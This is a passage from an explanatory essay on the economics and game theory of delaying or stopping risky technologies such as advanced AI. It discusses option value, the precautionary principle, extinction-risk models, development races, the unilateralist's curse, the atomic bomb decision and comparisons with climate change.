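So it can be right to delay a technology that is probably safe and has a positive expected value, even for someone who isn't risk-averse. Refusing to build it at all doesn't require proof of harm either. If the chance of danger were above about 13%, building now would lose on average, and people would have good reason to refuse even if they could learn nothing by waiting.

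False alarms weaken the case for waiting. If the research also has a probability *f* of wrongly identifying a safe technology as dangerous, waiting is worth 1 + 8*q* − 9*f*. With *q* at 0.5, waiting is the worse choice once *f* exceeds about 0.22.

The result in the example also may not hold when people can choose how much to build, rather than only whether to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the chance to learn favours building less in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

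### When only building reveals the danger

The usual case for waiting weakens when people can learn only by building, because *q* is then close to zero. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this argument about AI in an interview, saying that the only way to address its risks is "to ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

This is a good argument if people can withdraw the technology in time. Suppose that early use reveals the danger with probability *r*, soon enough to avoid the whole loss of 80. Building now is then worth 3 + 8*r*, and waiting is better only if *q* exceeds *r* by more than 0.25. But if the harm appears late, early use reveals it too late to help, so building now is worth only 3. Waiting is then better if research has more than a 25% chance of revealing the danger in another way, such as calculation, animal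 tests or the study of a similar technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models this contrast over two periods. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, then adjusts after learning more. Gans calls planners optimistic if, on present evidence, they expect the benefits to exceed the harm. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best initial level of adoption.

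| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | More adoption | Less if the planner is optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| Laboratories reveal harm | No change | Less if the planner is optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

A pessimistic planner with no prospect of learning more about an irreversible technology would not adopt it at all. Surprisingly, the prospect of learning can make a little adoption worthwhile as an experiment, provided the planner is not too pessimistic. This result assumes that harm grows in proportion to adoption, so that a small experiment does only a little damage.

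Whether a trial makes sense depends on the same assumption in the worked example. Suppose developers first build at a tenth of full scale, gaining 0.2 instead of 2 and risking 8 instead of 80. If the trial has a 50% chance of revealing a danger that exists, and they expand only when it reveals none, the plan is worth 4.8, almost as much as waiting for equally reliable research. But if the technology copies itself, even a small trial risks the full 80, and the plan is worth only 1.2. Building at full scale immediately would then be better, and waiting for the research would be better still.

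Guerreiro and colleagues recommend trials for AI. In their model, a regulator decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must first test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator decides whether to allow a full release. They prefer this to taxing the expected harm, because developers tend to be more optimistic than society and a regulator can't observe developers' beliefs. Their example of a limited release is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic offered to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about its risks. The recommendation assumes that people can withdraw the system after a test and that the harm from the test grows with the number of users, so it suits risks such as fraud or misinformation better than the risk that a system might escape its developer's control.

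### Gradual adoption

Slow adoption is another way to keep options open. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows more productive every year. The technology may turn out to cause a disaster, in which case some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, a planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe and lets more industries adopt it, starting with the least dangerous uses.

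In the paper's numerical example, the planner initially sees a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up. The planner's estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

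In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Second, faster growth places more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. The published version (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) limits the result to cases where the damage is large.

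The slow path results from assuming that adoption is partly irreversible and that knowledge comes with time alone, so the planner learns just as fast when nobody uses the technology as when everybody does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the second assumption as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. It fits asbestos poorly, because the evidence came from workers who had breathed the dust. Forty years without observed harm are reassuring only if the harm would have appeared by then.

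Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning, and for side effects that appear only after a technology has been used at some scale for long enough. They compare rules for a regulator who doesn't know what a firm has privately learned, or how far its interests differ from society's. The best guarantee against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may expand in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. A firm may still expand more slowly to keep its own options open, and this leaves society no worse off. Another advantage of the cap is that the regulator will still want to enforce it later.

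The result follows from judging rules by their worst case and assuming that expansion is irreversible and that the regulator can enforce a hard cap. It supports a particular form of regulation, but doesn't establish how low the limit should be.

### The precautionary principle

All these calculations need probabilities, and for a new technology those may be little better than guesses. The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions in that situation. Under its weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted a version of this in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, says that activities should not proceed when people do not fully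 understand their potential adverse effects.

The weak form permits waiting in the worked example but doesn't require it, because it leaves open which measures are worth taking. The strong form forbids building until someone has shown that the technology is safe. It would still forbid it if the chance of danger were 0.1% instead of 10%, even though building would then be worth almost 12.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that almost nobody disputes its weak form, but that its strong form is paralysing. Stopping also carries risks, so the strong form, taken literally, forbids both the technology and the ban. A ban on a pesticide may spread malaria, and a slow drug regulator may leave patients to die of diseases that a new drug would have treated. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give clear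 advice only because people notice some dangers, often new and vivid ones, and overlook others.

Nuclear power is a good example of the harm that stopping early can do, given how many people have died from the pollution of coal-fired power stations. *Radical Optionality* describes the view that calls to regulate speculative AI risks resemble earlier calls to regulate nuclear energy, which arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean electricity.

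Sunstein's objection defeats the version of the precautionary principle that demands proof of safety, but other versions survive it. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel replies that a precaution has to pass the same test as the technology. If the evidence that would justify a ban is equally good evidence that the ban could cause a comparable disaster, the principle does not recommend the ban. Often the two risks are unequal, as in the worked example, where the loss from waiting is 2 and the loss from a dangerous technology is 80.

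In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, face an unacceptable outcome under the other options, and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures. In those cases, he advises choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for advanced AI, because its benefits could be enormous.

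### Losses that nobody recovers from

A stronger reply is that ruinous losses should be treated differently from ordinary ones. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that averages mislead when recovery from a loss is impossible. If society could recover from each loss, building ten technologies like the one in the worked example would gain 30 on average. If a loss meant the end of civilization, the chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and a disaster with the tenth would make the gains from the first nine worthless. Even a 1% risk, taken a hundred times, leaves only a 37% chance of survival.

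This argument justifies much stricter limits on a few technologies without forbidding every new one. Taleb and colleagues wanted the precautionary principle to cover genetically modified crops but not nuclear power, because a nuclear accident does local damage. Their choice of crops is questionable, and the principle's scope depends on which harms are judged potentially ruinous. If it were enough that nobody could rule out ruin, almost any invention would qualify. A sensible test would require a plausible mechanism by which the damage spreads and cannot be stopped. The argument can also favour building a technology that would protect people against another ruinous danger.

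### Growth against extinction

Some economists weigh the risk of extinction against economic gains. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The only choice is when to stop using it. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further wealth. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. In this model, it is best to stop when that ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the annual extinction risk.

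How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure as relative risk aversion. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. People would then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a value of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, with a gain of 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk were 2%, they would not start at either value. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer depends on them and on risk aversion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly reports that with risk aversion above 1, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

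Jones finds an exception if AI also lengthens lives. Much larger risks then become acceptable, because the benefit is of the same kind as the loss and doesn't shrink as people get richer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds on that exception. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. This applies Sunstein's objection that waiting is also dangerous to AI. If people now have 40 years left on average, and medicine developed by superintelligence would give survivors 1,400, then building it at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

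When Bostrom allows for delay and for progress in safety research, the best wait is often between a few months and a few years. In many of the scenarios, developers should move quickly until they have a system capable enough to matter, then pause briefly before releasing it. Bostrom assumes that safety research will advance fastest during that pause, because researchers can finally study the real system. The pause also has option value because it gives developers time to test the system, but only if they act on the results, releasing it early if it passes and holding it back if it fails.

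These short delays depend mainly on the assumption that only people alive today count. Bostrom sets aside future generations, who would never exist after an extinction, and says in an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgement would have to consider other factors. Adding up life expectancy is doubtful even if only the living count. The same sum would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. The 97% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a government may impose.

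### Delay that makes the technology safer

In the worked example, research only reveals whether the technology is dangerous, but in practice it might also make the technology safer. If a delay reduced the chance of danger from 10% to below about 7.8%, waiting would be better than building now, even if nobody learned whether the technology was dangerous. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's model, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024), allows for safety progress during a pause. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that some pauses were worthwhile.

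How much protection a month of safety research buys is the central unknown in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan considers a regulator who wants to promise two things about AI: that the monthly risk of losing control of it will stay below a ceiling, and that development will finish no more than a year late. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. At full speed, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. (Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give much lower figures, with medians of 5 to 10%.)

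The final system in this scenario would pose about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve its risk nearly six times. If the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus a permitted delay of 12, but the developer also has to build the system in that time. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both meet the ceiling and keep the delay within 12 months.

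Gan proposes that developers work only on safety for up to a year, then follow the original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, they could develop at the old speed with a smaller share of it and use the rest for safety. If research were 69% as productive as assumed, developers would keep both promises, but an 8% chance of catastrophe would remain, far above what most people would accept from any other product. In the strictest version, the developer would also provide no service to customers for two and a half years.

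Bostrom and Gan draw opposite conclusions from slow safety research. Bostrom weighs risk against the years of life lost by waiting, so he usually treats very slow progress as a reason to release the system sooner, because people die while they wait for small improvements. In Gan's model, slow progress is a reason to wait longer, because the regulator has set a limit on risk in advance and the risk must fall below it before release. The deadline in Gan's model represents the time a rival would need to catch up and is unrelated to the danger of the technology.

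## Why do developers continue when they think the risk is serious?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed one decision-maker who is free to wait. When several developers compete, one that stops gives up its share of the benefits and may still suffer the disaster if a rival causes it. Whether stopping makes sense therefore depends on what the others will do.

### Three games

Game theorists describe such situations with payoff tables. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to stop or continue. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better, and only their ranking matters.

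In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get a payoff of 1, although each would have got 2 if both had stopped.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, each developer would stop if it were sure the other would. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. If both stop, neither has a reason to start again, but they can also get stuck continuing, because neither has a reason to stop alone.

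| Stag hunt | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A continues | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. In a game of Chicken between two developers, each wants to continue if the other stops, but would rather stop than have both continue.

| Chicken | B stops | B continues |
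|---|---|---|
| A stops | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The remedy depends on the game. Players in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties for continuing, or a relationship long enough for each to punish the other later. In a stag hunt, each player mainly needs a way to verify that the other has stopped. In chicken, a player gains by convincing the other that it will never stop, so a public vow to race can be a sensible tactic.

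### How the believed risk changes the game

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that developers can move from one game to another simply by changing their estimate of the risk. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1, losing it costs 1, a disaster costs everyone 9, and nothing changes if both stop. If the winner's AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a developer that continues alone can expect

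*(0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 9) = 0.5.*

This is better than the 0 it would get if both stopped, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, continuing alone is worth −1, so the developer would rather stop if its rival did, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The change happens at a 10% risk in this example and at *W*/(*W* + *D*) in general, where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a disaster. If a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the change happens at 1%.

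If haste makes AI more dangerous, the same numbers can also produce a game of chicken, which the essay does not discuss. Suppose the risk is 5% with one developer and 25% with two. Letting a rival develop AI alone is then worth −1.4, and racing it is worth −2.25, so a developer facing a determined rival should give way.

Even in a stag hunt, a developer needs some trust that its rival will stop before it stops itself. If the risk is 20%, it should stop if it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival will too. If the risk is 12%, it needs to be about 81% sure. Developers may also disagree about the risk. If one believes it is 5%, it will continue whatever its rival does, and a rival that believes it is 20% will then continue as well, because losing would be worse.

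The threshold depends heavily on how much people want to win. A reader of the essay pointed out that someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning very highly. If winning is as good as a disaster is bad, the threshold rises to 50%.

### Which game are AI developers in?

To identify which of the three games above a developer is in, an observer would need to know whether it would stop if it were certain that its rivals would stop, and whether it would stop if it were certain that they would continue. A developer would stop in the first case only in a stag hunt, and in the second only in chicken.

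At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. His answer fits a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do, though Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, also at Davos, said that an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries would be very hard to reach. He added that if the United States stopped selling those adversaries chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident they could work that out. So a developer may be playing different games with different rivals.

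Such statements are weak evidence, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when its rivals stop, so it has good reason to sound cooperative. Actions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence. A developer in a stag hunt should be willing to let inspectors in and to slow down when it can see that its rivals have. A developer that refuses verification its rivals have accepted probably wants to continue while they stop. In a game of chicken, developers should back down when a determined rival pulls ahead.

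In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that some would have shown restraint if their opponent had. It is unclear how far these results apply to companies with billions of dollars at stake.

Analysts also disagree about whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a model in which they do. Cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes existential risks that build up over time and threaten both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's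 dilemma, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) Officials may still choose to race knowing the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

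### How a race makes developers careless

Developers who continue still have to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is high, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

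A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *x* to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/*n* of the time. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

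*s* × *e*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The table gives the risk at full enmity for different levels of knowledge, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 4 | 5 teams, *µ* = 4 |
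|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities or those of their rivals. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead over the runner-up, so the danger is greatest when the two are almost level.

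More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

In the model, reducing enmity never increases the risk and can lower it. If two teams know nothing and *µ* is 1, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero. The alarming figures in the table are for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is an extreme assumption about commercial competitors. The model also lets each team choose only once, so teams can't stop or respond to each other.

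### What newer models change

Newer work supports the finding about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, as an industry splits into more firms, they shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

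*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers a scenario in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Three competing labs finish the dangerous period in 18 months. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two competing labs and 81% with four or five.

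The gap arises because each lab counts only part of the harm its speed may do but gets the whole advantage of arriving early. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the total hazard (the monthly risks added up) by about 0.083. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.0025 is enough. The contest for a commercial prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. Gan chose the strength of that contest to make the labs race at the speed the scenario assumed, so this breakdown doesn't measure what drives real companies. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

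The models differ most in their assumptions about information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Either firm can respond if the other speeds up, so the fear of setting off a race can keep both at a safe pace.

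Competing firms may race when the risk of disaster is moderate and hold back when it is high. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing no longer makes sense for them. Between these limits, either racing or a safe pace can last. For example, if *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

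Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain at moderate risks. If a firm can hide its internal progress until it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Placing outside evaluators in the labs could shorten the time that progress stays hidden. This is consistent with the 2013 result because the information is different. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice, whereas these firms learn whether a rival is holding back and can match its behavior.

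But faster information does not always help. In a companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent, and each firm may want to stop second. If detection is too slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to notice that it has stopped. If the firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, but much faster detection solves the problem.

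### When one mistaken actor is enough

Developers can go ahead with a dangerous technology even when they aren't competing with each other. Suppose that several people could each release it, that all of them want what is best for everyone, and that releasing it would do harm. Each judges the risk independently, and some are too optimistic, so the most optimistic person ends up deciding for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

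If each of *N* independent actors has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.*

If ten actors each have a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If each instead has a 2% chance every year, the chance that at least one goes ahead within ten years is about 87%. The 87% figure assumes that each actor makes a fresh judgement every year. Actors who judged correctly last year will often do so again, which would lower it.

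| | One decision, 5% each | Ten years, 2% a year each |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent actors | 40% | 87% |
| Enforcers stop half of the attempts | 22% | 63% |
| Enforcers stop nine in ten attempts | 5% | 18% |
| All ten share one judgement | 5% | 18% |

Stopping half of the attempts helps much less over ten years than it does once. Sharing information instead makes the actors' judgements less independent. If all ten pool what they know and reach the same conclusion, there is one judgement that could be wrong instead of ten, and pooling may also make that mistake less likely. A majority vote is safer still if their errors are independent, because six of the ten would have to be wrong at once.

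Sharing information has limits, because the information may be dangerous and well-informed people still disagree. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also suggest deferring to existing laws and institutions. People who cannot communicate can hold back if they think most of the others would not go ahead.

One objection to the rule is that mavericks have done much good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset excessive caution when people were more deferential. This reply is reasonable, but the rule still needs exceptions. Leaking a document also differs from releasing an organism, because other people can limit the consequences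 of the leak.

The same arithmetic can also make restraint harder. If a halt needs the consent of ten governments and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 40%.

### Returns, sunk costs and careers

Developers also find it harder to stop the longer they continue. One cause is increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes cheaper or more useful as more people use it. Sales pay for better versions, other companies build products that depend on it, and workers learn the skills it requires. An alternative that might have been as good at the start looks worse each year because nobody has worked as hard to improve it.

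Sunk costs, which nobody can recover, have a similar effect. Suppose a company can spend 100 on a plant that will earn 110. If it learns before building that the plant will probably cause harm for which it will have to pay 30, it drops the plan, because it would lose 20 overall. If it learns this after building, it keeps the plant running, because the 100 is already spent and the plant can still earn 80. Both decisions are rational, so evidence that would have justified not building the plant doesn't justify closing it. Managers who dislike admitting a loss may keep the plant running even longer.

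AI data centres show how large such commitments can become. In January 2025, OpenAI and partners including SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Oracle and Meta have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and lenders will expect repayment even if the centres earn less than the companies hoped.

Money that companies have promised but not yet spent is not a sunk cost. How much of it they could save by stopping depends on the terms for cancelling their contracts. Data centres would also keep some value if work on more powerful AI halted, because they can run existing models. These commitments therefore make it harder to give up AI than to hold it at its present level, though companies that borrowed or built because they expected better models would resist both.

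Career choices add to entrenchment, partly because they affect who works in a field. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who think a project is a bad idea may never gain the ability to carry it out. A vote among those who could build the technology would therefore lean towards building it. Resignations can have the same effect, because the most worried people leave and more confident colleagues make the next decision.

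### The decision to build the atomic bomb

In early 1939, Szilard asked physicists in the United States and France to keep quiet about the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. In April it published evidence that each split releases several neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction plausible, so the other groups' silence could no longer keep this secret. Physicists in Germany alerted their government that same month.

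The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had made the same discovery and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project, according to Bostrom et al. Szilard also turned from secrecy to racing. He and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, and after some prompting from the British, the US government started the Manhattan Project to build a bomb as fast as possible.

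Bostrom recounts that many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger that Germany might get the bomb first. Given that belief, continuing made sense in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But the belief was wrong, because the German effort never came close to a bomb. Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up. He had earlier helped start another bomb project by speaking to a few colleagues, but his departure did not stop this one.

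Work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat described his colleagues' reasons for continuing. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they spoke out. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is the recollection of one man who had left the project, but none of the reasons he reports depended on the threat of a German bomb.

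Szilard stayed and argued for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area instead of a city. The government rejected the idea. After the war, many of the scientists campaigned for international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little say in nuclear policy.

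## How is this like climate change, and how is it different?

A few governments decided whether to build the atomic bomb, but climate change involves almost every government and billions of people. They have been trying to deal with it together since 1992, when governments adopted the UN climate convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. The convention's record is therefore good evidence of how well people can limit a harm they saw coming but profit from causing.

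### Why warming is hard to stop

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so warming depends on how much people have emitted in total, and halving annual emissions would only slow it. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that five more years of emissions at the current rate would add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). At that rate, a 20-year delay in responding would add about 0.4°C.

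Temperatures should roughly stop rising once net emissions reach zero, but they would stay high for centuries, because carbon dioxide leaves the air slowly and the oceans have stored a great deal of heat. People could lower them faster only by taking carbon dioxide out of the air or by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, which would leave the gas already there in place. UNEP's most ambitious remaining scenario requires removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, equal to eight years of emissions at the current rate, and UNEP is unsure that anyone can remove that much.

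Long-lived equipment commits people to future emissions. A coal-fired power station that emits 5 million tonnes a year will emit 200 million tonnes over a 40-year life. Once the station is running, a solar farm can replace it only by costing less than its coal and wages, because the money to build the station has already been spent.

The people who pay for cutting emissions are mostly not the people who benefit. When a country that would suffer 2% of the world's climate damage cuts its emissions, its voters pay the full cost now, but the country gets only 2 cents' worth of protection for every dollar of damage it prevents. Much of that protection goes to citizens who are still children or not yet born.

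Some parts of the climate system can also pass a point of no return before the damage is obvious. Milkoreit (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, writes that the world's warm-water coral reefs have reached that point and will probably die back over the next two decades. Many living reefs may therefore be impossible to save.

### What the Paris Agreement has achieved

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. In October 2026, UNEP reported that it was too late to avoid overshooting 1.5°C. On the lowest path still available, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains. That path would require countries to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their current pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

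UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if governments also meet their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C under current policies, but 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges.

The outlook is still better than it was in 2015, when UNEP expected 3–3.5°C of warming. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in this improvement. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, but by only 0.8% a year over the following decade. At the old rate, they would have been about 9% higher by 2025. It is hard to know how much the agreement contributed, because solar and wind power also grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts,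 and countries would have built some of that capacity anyway to save money.

Emissions have not clearly started to fall. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. The delay has made it harder to limit warming. If countries had started in 2019, they could have kept warming close to 1.5°C by cutting emissions by 5% a year. They now have to cut by 5.7% a year even to follow a path that overshoots 1.5°C.

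### Climate change and new technologies compared

A dangerous technology becomes more like climate change as it spreads, so it helps to compare them at two points in the technology's spread.

| | Climate change | A technology with few developers | The same technology in wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Billions of people, nearly 200 governments | A few companies, laboratories or states | Millions or billions of users |
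| Visibility of the activity | High: power stations are hard to hide | Often low | High, though its effects may be hard to see |
| Speed | Decades | Months or years | Years or decades |
| Threshold for disaster | Several, at uncertain levels | Unknown, and possibly the first release | Unknown |
| Substitutes | Good for electricity, poorer for flying and cement | Hardly needed, since nobody depends on it yet | Fewer each year, as older skills and firms disappear |
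| Who gains by continuing | Almost everyone who uses energy | Developers and investors | Users, employers, workers and governments |
| Can people reverse the harm? | Only slowly and at great cost | Yes, unless it copies itself or causes a disaster | Sometimes |

On most of these points, a technology with few developers is easier to stop than climate change. The main exception is that partial success is worth much less. If the countries responsible for half of all emissions cut theirs to zero, the world would warm about half as fast, even if the others cut nothing. With a dangerous self-copying organism, one release may be enough to cause the harm, however many laboratories hold back. So a climate treaty is worth having even if several large countries ignore it, while a similar treaty on self-copying organisms might only delay a release.

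Climate agreements are also easier to verify. Governments can work out a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, and satellites can photograph its power stations. A small laboratory can work in secret, and so can a software company, unless it needs a scarce input that governments can track.

Substitutes work better for energy than they would for a technology that people want in order to beat a rival. A household doesn't care whether its electricity comes from coal or sunlight, so cheap solar panels reduce the demand for coal. A government that wants a military advantage over its neighbours will not accept a safer substitute that doesn't provide one.

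### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

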